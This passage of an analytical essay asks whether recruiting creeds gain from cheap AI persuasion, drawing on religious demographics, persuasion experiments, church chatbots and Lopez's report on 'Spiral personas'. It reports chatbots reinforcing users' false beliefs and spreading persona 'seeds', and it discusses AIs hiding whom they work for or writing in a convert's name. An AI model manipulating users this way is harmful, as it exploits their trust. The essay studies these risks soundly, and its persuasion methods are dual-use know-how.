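The course had a more lasting effect on which church people identified with than on how religious they were. At thirty months, people offered the values lessons were 3.6 percentage points less likely to call themselves Catholic, and some had moved to Protestantism. In communities that received no program, 70 percent of people were Catholic.

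The study included about 25 households in each community, so a shift of 3.6 percent is roughly one person per community, if each household is counted once. The full course took only about 22 hours of teaching, and the values lessons were one of its three parts. By this estimate, winning a convert took far less effort here than it does for the Latter-day Saints or the Witnesses. But the estimate leaves out the pastor's preparation, the work of organizing the course, and the food supplements and medical care that charity staff gave families. The people who switched also made a fairly small change, from one kind of Christianity to another. And the researchers set out to measure faith and welfare, so the trial doesn't show whether anybody who switched went on to recruit others.

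### Growth by birth and growth by switching

The size of a religious population depends on births, deaths and departures as well as conversions. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) separates these effects using more than 2,700 censuses and surveys. It measures switching by comparing the religion that adults aged 18 to 54 say they grew up in with the one they say they belong to now.

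| Group | Change in share of world population, 2010–2020 | Children per woman, 2010–15 | Left, per 100 raised in the group | Joined, per 100 raised in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | up 1.8 points | 3.1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Religiously unaffiliated | up 0.9 points | 1.7 | 7.5 | 24.2 |
| Hindus | steady | near the world average | about 1 | about 1 |
| Buddhists | down 0.8 points | 1.6 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
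| Christians | down 1.8 points | 2.7 | 17.1 | 5.5 |

Christianity and Islam both teach their followers to spread the faith, yet Islam's share rose by as much as Christianity's fell. Islam gained 347 million people in the decade, almost entirely because Muslims are young and have large families. Conversions into Islam roughly matched departures from it. Three people left Christianity for each one who joined, and these losses outweighed its high birth rate. For both religions, having children and keeping them in the faith mattered more than converting outsiders.

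These figures understate recruiting in some ways. Pew's researchers counted moves between seven broad categories, so they missed Catholics who became Pentecostals, and much of the hardest missionary work happens inside Christianity. They also had no switching data for countries with 8 percent of the world's population and assumed that nobody there had switched. They could not isolate switching between 2010 and 2020, so the rates describe the last few decades as a whole. People may also stay in a religion for reasons other than contentment. In some Muslim countries, leaving the faith brings legal penalties or a break with one's family.

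### Views that grow or last without recruiters

The religiously unaffiliated gained more people from switching than any other group, though they have almost no missionaries. They grew by 270 million in the decade, to 1.9 billion, even though they are older than most religious groups and have fewer children. Their share of the population rose by at least five percentage points in 35 countries. Over the same period, the Christian share fell by 14 points in the United States and 20 in Australia, and it rose substantially only in Mozambique. Neither campaigning by some atheists nor past suppression of religion by force under communist governments explains why so many people in rich democracies stopped calling themselves Christian.

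This is a serious counterexample to the claim that views that include a duty to recruit must win. It is weaker evidence that modest values will prosper, because "no religion" is not a set of values. The category includes convinced atheists, people with private spiritual beliefs and people who rarely think about the matter. Any of them might still join a political movement that recruits as hard as a church.

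The unaffiliated have 1.7 children per woman, so they can keep growing for long only if religious families keep failing to pass on their faith. Barnes expected AI to improve retention. An AI tutor that kept more young Christians in the church would slow the growth of the unaffiliated, even if it converted none of them.

Hindus and Jews mostly do not look for converts, and they show that a group can keep its share of the world's population through retention alone. There were 1.2 billion Hindus in 2020, or 14.9 percent of the world's population, the same share as in 2010. Only about one in a hundred people raised Hindu had left, and a similar number had joined. Pew Research Center did find losses in some places, such as Nepal, where for every 100 people raised Hindu, 4.3 had left and only 0.3 had joined. Jews also kept their share, about 0.2 percent. In Israel few people entered or left Judaism,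 and in the United States departures exceeded arrivals by less than the margin of error.

These religions all survived, however, and looking only at survivors can make any trait they share seem to have helped them survive. The public cults of Rome disappeared, as did a great many local religions in Europe, Africa and the Americas, most of which had no duty to convert strangers. Christianity and Islam, which replaced many of them, now include 54 percent of the world's people. This replacement is the best historical evidence for selection in favor of views that recruit, but it is hard to interpret because both religions spread through empire, trade and law as well as preaching.

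### The Shakers

The Shakers, an American Protestant sect, required celibacy, so they could gain members only through conversion and by raising other people's children. Their history therefore separates recruiting from upbringing almost as cleanly as an experiment would. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, whole families joined, though the fathers often left soon afterwards, and the Shakers took in hundreds of orphans after the Civil War.

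For a while this worked. The Shakers peaked at around 4,500 people in more than twenty villages in the mid-1800s, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *The Shakers Timeline*. Then recruits became scarce. Federal religious censuses, cited in *United Society of Believers (Shakers)*, counted 516 members in 1906, 367 in 1916 and 192 in 1926. In 1963 the society's leader, Emma King, refused to accept any more converts, but the village at Sabbathday Lake in Maine defied her. It is now the only village left, with a handful of members. Meanwhile, Potz's *American Shakers* describes how mainstream America absorbed Shaker culture once it no longer saw celibate, pacifist communes as a challenge. Many people admired the Shakers but never considered joining them.

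If members stay for thirty years on average, a church without births loses about one in thirty each year and needs new converts equal to 3.3 percent of its membership to maintain its size. In their record year, the Latter-day Saints gained converts equal to 2.2 percent of their membership. The Witnesses added 3.1 percent in 2023, including their own children. At those rates, two of the most energetic missionary churches in the world would slowly shrink if their members were celibate.

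### How much a duty to recruit explains

Recruiting can explain most of a new movement's growth. Births alone could not have turned a few hundred Christians into millions by the year 300, and converts still made up four-fifths of the people who joined the Latter-day Saints in 2025. But a duty to recruit was far from sufficient, even for new movements. Many other sects have preached just as earnestly and remained tiny, but the well-documented churches are mostly ones that succeeded.

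The duty to convert others explains much less about which large, established groups grow. Over the last few decades, birth rates and retention have mattered more, and the group that gained the most from people switching religion barely recruited at all. No two religions have differed only in whether they told their members to convert others, so any exact share of past success credited to that duty would be a guess.

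The historical record supports the first premise well, since some groups have recruited far harder than others for centuries. It supports the third only in part, because converts sometimes recruit in turn, but too rarely to keep growth compounding once a movement has reached millions of people.

All of this happened when winning a convert took a lot of work. In 2023, the average Witness won a convert about every thirty-two years. If each baptism had taken a tenth as many hours of preaching, and Witnesses had preached just as much, that would have been about every three years. If the new members had then done the same, the Witnesses would have grown by about 30 percent a year, and birth rates would have made little difference.

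## How far AI lowers the price of changing a mind

Experiments now partly support the argument's second premise, that AI can make each convert much cheaper to win. In short text conversations, AI shifts people's opinions more than trained human persuaders do, and each conversation costs only a few cents to run. But finding someone willing to talk still costs dollars, and most of the effect fades within a year. Nearly all the experiments are about politics, and changing someone's mind about a policy is much easier than changing their religion or way of life.

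### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test so far, with four experiments and 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

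The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control chat did. The figure was 4.7 points for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. Their effect then rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

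The AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Among both humans and AIs, those who made more claims were more persuasive. Any recruiter with an AI can produce text at the higher volume, which coaching did not enable the debaters to do.

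In experiments, AI has also become more persuasive than campaign videos. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, May 2025) found the two about equally persuasive. Newer models did better that August. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by 20.3 percentage points after a conversation with AI and by 13.5 points after a campaign video. The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words per conversation, which fits the explanation based on volume. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

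AI is not always more persuasive than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a chat partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for, and quiz takers earned money for being right. Quiz takers went along with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 percent of the time and with human persuaders 59.9 percent. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results vary a lot between studies and that differences in context explain much of the variation.

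### How much more persuasive AI could become

In an earlier and larger study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes conversational AI persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

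Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much training computation added only about 1.6 points. How developers refined a model after its initial training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a scoring system to predict which of a dozen or more replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, as high as one version of GPT-4o. A poor sect could therefore be nearly as persuasive as a rich one, so how hard each group recruits may matter more than which has the best AI.

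Giving the model details such as a person's opinions, reasons, age and political leanings, so that it could tailor its message, helped surprisingly little, adding less than half a point on average. In the story of the two communities, one good letter for everybody might have worked almost as well as the assistant's separate letter to each neighbor. But the model's details about each person came from a short questionnaire, and an AI that had talked with someone for a year would know much more.

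When every setting was chosen for persuasion, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Developers might achieve a larger effect, because the scoring system was trained on only 56,283 conversations. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes calculated that $100 million could pay people for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI, each followed by a question about what they now believed.

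### From a survey answer to a change of creed

In the two-view model, converts change sides and act on their new view. A higher number on a survey scale is weak evidence of that kind of conversion, because it doesn't show whether the change lasts, affects what people do, or extends to their identity or creed.

Even survey answers seem harder to move when they are close to a person's identity. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for the candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effects were above 10 points. Most people had probably thought much less about the drug proposal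 than about the candidates. A religion someone grew up in is likely at least as hard to change as a choice of candidate.

Some of the change lasts. After a month, about a third of the effect remained in the presidential experiment, and 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained in the *Science* study. For the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to AIs, debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered the same questions again, and participants in the fourth experiment, on charitable giving, got a new bonus that they could share with Save the Children. The table gives each effect relative to the control group.

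| Outcome | After talking to an AI | After talking to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy, immediately | +12.9 points | +7.3 points |
| Agreement with the same policy, typically ten months later | +1.9 points | +0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Donation from a £1 bonus, immediately | +21p | +7p |
| Donation from a new £1 bonus, about 4.5 months later | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

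Only about a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions remained after ten months. The lasting effect is therefore much smaller than the headline effect, though both came from a single conversation that nobody followed up.

AI can also change what people do, at least when the act is easy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults on real petitions, including one against the suffering of mother pigs. Signing meant giving a name and email address to a campaign group. After a conversation with AI, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But they gave the group only about 8p more from their study bonus, and made only 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that raised money with each click, up to 100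 clicks. Religious commitment takes far more effort than any of these acts.

The conversations that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but were the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A missionary movement could therefore gain from AI by using it to get inactive members to recruit, even if the AI itself converted no one.

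None of these experiments measured whether people adopted a new creed. The paper on debaters cites a 2026 study on moral questions, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett. The closest evidence on religion is the Philippine trial of evangelism by human pastors, in which the shift away from Catholicism outlasted the rise in religiosity. Fading survey scores therefore do not prove that conversions by AI would fade too.

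### The cost of one more supporter

Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost to win a supporter with AI. Running a conversation cost about 5 cents, but getting someone to have one cost far more. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of the AI. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the total to $2.64 per conversation. Through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, a conversation cost $2.39.

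In one experiment, an AI conversation raised support for a tuition policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. At that rate, one more supporter costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising.

This comparison depends heavily on how much of an experimental effect would persist in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video ad's effect would persist, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14. They used the lowest answer for the ads but assumed that the chatbots' whole effect would persist. The table applies the same assumption to both.

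| Share of the effect that survives | Cost per supporter, video ads | Cost per supporter, AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |

Ads are far cheaper in every row. Conversations probably keep more of their effect than ads do, since someone who types replies is paying attention, but the paid volunteers on Prolific seemed more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta. Newer chatbots may also be cheaper per supporter. If the 20-point effect from August 2025 faded at the same rate, the estimate of $48 to $74 would fall to about $31 to $47. But the evidence does not yet show that persuading people with AI costs less per supporter than advertising.

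All but the highest of these costs per supporter are tiny compared with the roughly $6,400 of labor behind each Latter-day Saint convert. But gaining a supporter here means only that one more person agrees with a tuition policy five weeks after a chat, which is a much smaller change than a religious conversion.

A conversation now costs about $3, including the cost of finding a listener. At that price, view A in the two-view model would take about 150 years to reach half the population, compared with 510 years at $10 and 5 years at ten cents. AI has brought the cost of the conversation itself below ten cents, but the cost of finding listeners has not fallen with it.

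### What remains scarce when talk is cheap

Even if running the AI were free, the $3.68 conversation would still cost $3.63. When Chen and colleagues offered $1 for a chat, 8,253 people saw the ad, but only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 new supporters.

A low response rate matters less to a small creed than to a political campaign. A campaign needs a majority by election day, so it has to reach people who would rather not talk. A creed held by 1 percent of the population can double its membership by winning over another 1 percent. The people who answer its ads may also be the most open to joining, such as people who are lonely or already in doubt. The experiments cannot show how common such people are, because in most of them the researchers chose the topic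 and paid participants to talk about it.

Rival messages also limit persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) suggests that AI might have little overall effect because content from the two sides of an argument could cancel out. Most of these experiments cannot test that, since each participant heard from only one side before answering questions. Outside the laboratory, friends, clergy and other chatbots would have time to reply. But messages can cancel out only if both sides send them, so cancellation is more likely between two missionary creeds than between a missionary creed and one that makes little effort to convert people.

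Trust in an AI depends more on whose side it seems to be on than on whether people know it is an AI. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages raised support for policies by 9.74 points on average, and labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues' chatbots were just as persuasive when they identified themselves as AI as when they claimed to be human. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions when those people thought it was politically biased. A chatbot that openly works for a church would probably face the same suspicion, which gives recruiters a reason to hide whom the AI works for. Rules on persuasive AI could address that.

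### The case for expecting little

Skeptics think that people are hard to persuade, whatever the technology. *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper by the philosopher Robin McKenna, argues that people have evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart. On this view, advertising and propaganda therefore tend to have small effects, and AI may never do much better than human persuaders. McKenna still worries about AI, but mainly because a few powerful groups could use it to produce persuasive arguments on a huge scale.

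Barnes accepted much of this. She did not expect a stranger to find a quick way to change anyone's important beliefs, because people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly in the human past. She also noted that only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite everything campaigns spent on them.

Another reason for doubt is that people may mostly accept messages they already wanted to hear. The petition experiments partly support this, since most of the extra signatures came from people who were already sympathetic. The opinion results from the debater experiments fit less well. After talking to an AI, 48 percent of people who began by opposing a policy supported it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to human persuaders.

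McKenna's argument also relied on earlier studies, which found AI roughly as persuasive as people. AI has since beaten champion debaters, so it can be considerably more persuasive than skilled humans in a single conversation. The fading effects are stronger evidence for the skeptics. People may shift their views somewhat when they hear many claims at once, then return to their old views once they are back among friends and familiar news sources.

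The main reply is that nearly all this evidence comes from brief contact with strangers. Barnes argued that the real limit on human persuaders is the time they can give each person. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than canvassers do, and an AI could spend as much time with someone as a partner does. If the person trusted it and came back before the effect of the last conversation wore off, it would not need to change their mind permanently in one conversation. On this view, the fact that one conversation's effect has mostly faded after ten months is weak evidence about the influence of a companion that someone talks to every evening.

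### Companions and assistants

Barnes gave a 15 percent chance that the most persuasive kind of AI would arrive well before long-term planning did. After talking to this AI for as long as they liked, about half of people would trust it above all other sources for several days. She gave a 30 percent chance to a companion that about half of people would bond with emotionally within months, and that would influence their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner. She also gave 30 percent to an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that about half of people would turn to it on questions they could not check, and let it filter their news.

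Emotional bonds with AI seem to form quickly, at least among people who want them. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. These people had already chosen to use a companion, so others might be slower to bond. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers tested attachment more directly by telling participants that the servers were about to shut down and recording who chose to say goodbye to their AI.

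Hackenburg and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Nobody has to pay these users to talk to a chatbot, so the main cost in Chen and colleagues' estimate disappears.

It is much less clear how far such relationships change what people believe. Liu and colleagues' quiz gives a small hint, because each person dealt with the same partner for ten questions. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question. Quiz takers followed it less and less when it argued for wrong answers, with no clear decline when it argued for right ones. People who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers became less likely to follow its advice on other questions. This fits Barnes's description of the assistant, which earns trust by being right about things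 its user can check. An assistant that was honest about the weather, taxes and medicine might keep that trust for years and then use it on a question about God, where the user has no comparable way to catch a mistake.

Barnes's odds are therefore hard to evaluate. The bonding she expected has begun to appear, but the studies described here do not measure whether years with a companion change a person's values. AI's ability to persuade also may not be far ahead of its ability to plan. Barnes's group, METR, found that the length of software and other tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, as Chen, Kalla and Le note.

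If long relationships do prove persuasive, they would change the price of a convert more than greater skill at debate would. At 5 cents a conversation, talking to someone every day for a year costs about $18. A church that ran its own AI companion would pay a few dollars, once, to find each listener. Getting people to choose the church's companion over one that promotes no creed could still be expensive.

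## Converts who set their own AI to recruit

A church that pays for all of its own AI persuasion can win converts only as fast as it can raise money. But the argument's third premise describes growth in which a convert pays for an AI to recruit others, and some of those recruits do the same.

Suppose it costs $100 in AI and advertising to win one lasting convert. A sponsor who spends $1 million a year wins 10,000 converts a year, or 120,000 in twelve years. A sect of 1,000 people who each spend $50 a year on recruiting wins only 500 in its first year. But if every convert also spends $50 a year, the sect grows by half each year, and after twelve years it has about 130,000 members, more than the sponsor has won. If only one convert in five spends the $50, the sect has about 11,700 members after twelve years.

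The loop therefore depends heavily on how many converts go on to recruit, and large churches have struggled to keep that number high. Delegating the work to AI could raise it by reducing the effort required. A convert who would never knock on a stranger's door might still type one instruction and pay a small monthly bill.

### What delegation adds

The most obvious gain is in hours. The average Jehovah's Witness preached for 208 hours in 2023. An AI running nonstop would work 8,760 hours a year, 42 times as many, and could hold many conversations at once. But extra hours help only if people will listen, and finding listeners is now the hard part. Converts have an advantage here over a wealthy sponsor because their friends and relatives will open their messages. In the Latter-day Saint records that Stark cited, first meetings in a friend's home led to conversion about 500 times as often as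 calls on strangers. An AI could use those ties by writing to a convert's friends in the convert's name, though this may stop working once the friends notice.

AI also lets a convert who speaks one language recruit in dozens. Jesus Film Project's *How AI and Evangelism Work Together to Reach Every Nation* describes an Uber ride in California during which an Ethiopian, a New Zealander and an Armenian prayed together through live AI translation. *Over 600,000 people using SBC International Mission Board AI tool ‘FaithBot’* (Gryboski, 2026) reports that FaithBot, which the Southern Baptist Convention's International Mission Board launched in April 2025, works in English and 25 other languages. A small creed that has run out of likely recruits in one country could start recruiting in another without training anyone.

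Tailoring the message to the listener probably adds less, as the British experiments suggest. But a convert could tell the AI far more about his brother than a questionnaire would reveal, such as details of the brother's divorce and drinking.

The largest gain from using AI to recruit may be persistence. Human recruiters lose interest, but an AI with a standing instruction would keep recruiting until somebody canceled the instruction, perhaps long after its owner had stopped attending services. In the two-view model at ten cents a conversation, view A stalls at about 19 percent of the population if recruiters stop after two years but takes over if they never stop.

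### Missionaries who give nothing up

Delegation also removes the missionary's sacrifice, which may have been much of the reason people were persuaded. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that people learn most readily from those who act in ways that would be foolish if they did not believe what they were saying. Someone who says a blue mushroom is safe is more convincing after eating one. Fasting, celibacy and long hours of prayer can persuade in the same way. They are costly displays, acts that would be a large sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief.

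A Jehovah's Witness who goes door to door gives up a Saturday morning and risks rude treatment. A letter from an AI costs its owner a few cents, and someone who didn't believe its message could send it just as easily. If Henrich is right that such sacrifices make a belief more convincing, the letter should convince fewer people than the visit, even if it is better written.

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, tested this idea in two temples. At Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, a robot named Mindar gives sermons in one building and human priests preach in another. The researchers gave 398 departing visitors 1,000 yen each and invited them to donate some to the temple. Sixty-eight percent of those who had heard the robot donated, compared with 80 percent of those who had heard a human. The sermons differed, and so did the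 audiences, since 39 percent of the robot's audience already believed in God, compared with 62 percent of the other. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier donations.

They then ran an experiment in a Taoist temple in Singapore, choosing at random which days a robot would preach and which days a human would. Both delivered the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*. Among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot rated the preacher more than a point less credible on a five-point scale and gave about a quarter less money. They also agreed less often to hand out flyers for the temple and were less inclined to pass on the sermon. The last two results bear most directly on the loop because they concern whether a listener goes on to recruit.

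These visitors had already come to a temple, so the experiments are better evidence about keeping believers committed than about winning new ones. The robots also recited a fixed text and, unlike chatbots, could not answer questions. In experiments on policy, telling people that an AI wrote a message did not significantly change its effect. The two sets of results are compatible if people judge a policy mainly by the facts and a religion partly by what its followers are willing to do for it.

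Missionaries could reply that AI gives believers more time for acts of sacrifice. A Jehovah's Witness who left the door-knocking to an AI would free up 208 hours a year to nurse the sick or run a food bank, and outsiders might find that more convincing than a magazine. The AI could tell people about this work and introduce anyone interested to the believers doing it. A group that did both might recruit better than humans or AI alone.

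But the human work would then limit how far the effort per convert could fall. A Latter-day Saint convert takes about 640 hours of missionary labor. If AI did nine-tenths of that work, 64 hours would remain, a tenfold fall. In the two-view model, view A would then take 51 years to reach half the population, compared with six months if the effort fell a thousandfold. Believers might also spend the time they saved on something other than good works, and converts who joined a church that asked little of its members might do little for it.

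### How churches use AI now

Christians who preach to the public trace their duty to the Great Commission, in which Jesus tells his followers to "make disciples of all nations". Evangelical Focus' *The use of AI in proclamation evangelism* (2026) considers how AI fits that duty. Several missions already use AI.

The Seventh-day Adventist Church in South America has one of the longest records of recruiting by chatbot. In 2017 its media network launched Esperanza, which gives Bible studies over messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Adventist News reports that Esperanza supported more than 278,000 students between 2019 and 2023, and that there were 1,905 decisions to be baptized in the same period. That is about 380 decisions a year, or one for every 146 students. The developers added generative AI only recently, so these results mostly come from an older chatbot that was much worse at answering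 open-ended questions.

For comparison, the Southern Baptist mission board once recruited 183 volunteers to answer people who responded to its online ads during the Olympics. According to The Alabama Baptist's *New chapter digital strategies open doors for global missions*, nearly 7,500 people started a conversation and 43 professed new faith in Christ.

| Program | Who did the talking | People reached | Reported result |
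|---|---|---|---|
| Esperanza, 2019–2023 | Chatbot | more than 278,000 students | 1,905 baptismal decisions, about 1 in 146 |
| Olympics campaign | 183 volunteers | nearly 7,500 conversations | 43 professions of faith, about 1 in 174 |
| FaithBot, first year | Chatbot, with referral to people | more than 600,000 users in English | no conversion figure given |

The similar rates do not show that a chatbot converts people as well as a volunteer does. Neither program had a control group, someone who signs up for a Bible study course is probably more interested than someone who taps on an ad, and deciding to be baptized is a bigger step than professing faith. On average, four volunteers together won fewer than one convert, which helps explain why a mission would want machines to handle the first contact.

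People who make a decision of faith online also tend not to follow up on it. Global Media Outreach, an online ministry, has historically moved only 5 to 10 percent of the people who indicate a decision into further steps such as meeting a mentor or finding a local church, according to Christianity Today. At that rate, two to four of the 43 people who professed faith in the Olympics campaign would have taken such steps.

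Perhaps for this reason, the Southern Baptists present FaithBot as a way to find people rather than to convert them. Don Barger, who directs AI work at the mission board, calls it "a front door". He told Gryboski that it passes serious conversations about faith to human responders and that preaching, praying and counseling should stay with people. He also said it has an advantage over human missionaries, because people often tell a missionary what they think he wants to hear, and in some countries it is dangerous to admit religious doubts to a foreigner. People asked FaithBot questions that some of them had carried for decades.

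Missions also use AI to help human recruiters. Payne's *Use of AI Guardrails in Missions* describes using FaithBot to train students in evangelism. The mission board often uses AI to make pictures for its social media posts, so that people in a group it wants to reach will see faces like their own and stop to read. The Alabama Baptist's *IMB social media ad leads to Bible studies, baptisms* (2025) reports that one ad eventually led to baptisms in the Middle East.

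Some ministries with a duty to convert limit their use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Evangelism and Faith*, the online ministry Need Him Global promises never to let AI replace live conversations with people who are looking for faith. It criticizes other groups for using chatbots to generate "salvations" without human contact, and argues that pressuring visitors into a decision leaves them more confused. Groups with a duty to recruit can also have strong views about how to do it, and those views may slow their recruiting.

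Almost all of this is central outreach, in which an organization builds and pays for a chatbot to reach an audience. The loop requires converts who use AI to recruit others themselves, and the published figures don't include them. EUD News' *Empowering Communicators GAiN South America Trains on Artificial Intelligence for Ministry* profiles one such convert, Lúcio Martins, a lapsed Adventist who came back after seeing a post that read, "Can I pray for you?" A human evangelist taught him over WhatsApp. Before his baptism, Martins was giving Bible studies and sharing the church's AI Bible instructor with others. "If I weren't a missionary, it wouldn't make sense to want to be baptized," he said. He handed part of the missionary work to an AI, but a person had won him back, and he still did much of the work himself.

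General-purpose assistants can influence conversion even if no missionary has instructed them. Adventist News reports that Elisângela de Cássia, a Brazilian fashion designer, asked a chatbot which church would be best for following the Bible, and that the answer helped confirm her decision to become an Adventist. She had been studying the Bible for years, so the chatbot probably did little more than help her finish deciding. But Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* reports that AI models systematically encourage people to convert to some faiths and away from others. Because general-purpose assistants have hundreds of millions of users, even a slight bias could sway more people than all the missionary chatbots together. The bias would benefit whichever faiths a model's training happened to favor, whether or not they recruit.

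### The Spiral personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes the case that most resembles the full loop, which began without a church or a missionary. It involves a group of chatbot characters that Lopez calls Spiral personas, whose conversation keeps returning to spirals, recursion and their own awakening. A user, nearly always of OpenAI's ChatGPT, would come to believe that a particular being had woken up inside the chatbot, and within weeks would be posting its manifestos on Reddit.

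Many users also posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Others saved "spores", files that let the same character carry on in a new chat or on another company's model. Some set up forums and websites to promote Spiralism, a quasi-religious outlook that chatbots seem to have largely written. By the summer of 2025, some of these users were posting almost nothing in their own words. Lopez tried a few of the seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half of them produced a similar character.

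This has most of the parts of the loop. A conversation with an AI changes what someone believes, the person then uses AI to write material for others, and some of that material persuades them. But most of the content came from the chatbot, and so did the reason to recruit, rather than from a person who started with a creed and told an AI to spread it. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped in a chat window would see helping others like it to wake up as an act of kindness.

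One reader thought Lopez had paid too little attention to such reasons. The reader argued that describing users as hosts of an infection is like describing Christians without mentioning what they believe, and that it gives no way to predict which ideas will spread. Another replied that the pattern spreads in the same way whether or not its claims are true. Both can be right, since even a false claim can give people a reason to pass it on. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity motivated many users, but thought the chatbots had also inflated the users' sense of their own importance.

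Lopez found the cases by reading hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts without help from AI. This was a reasonable way to discover a pattern, but it cannot show how common the pattern was. It misses people who never posted in public and people who tried a seed and lost interest. Lopez judged most of the cases harmful, mainly because the chatbots reinforced false beliefs. Readers cannot check that judgment because Lopez left out individual users' delusions to protect those users.

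A more serious problem is that much of the apparent spread may have come from one chatbot producing similar characters in many places at once, rather than from users influencing one another. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, just after OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on March 27. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI withdrew that model for a few days. Users were often upset to find that strangers had posted the same insights, so the users had probably reached them separately.

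Still, seeds clearly can work, and in the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with one. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many cases began with another user's prompt, and Lopez's method could not supply that number. Without it, nobody can say whether each case led to more than one new case on average, which a belief needs to keep spreading by itself. The Spiral personas show that the loop can happen, but not whether it can sustain itself, and many users had drifted back to their old interests within months.

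Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. The next day, an account there announced Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans. AIs appeared to have begun converting each other. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) checked how much of this the agents had done by themselves. Their software activated them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li took regular posting as a sign that an agent was running on its own and irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting it.

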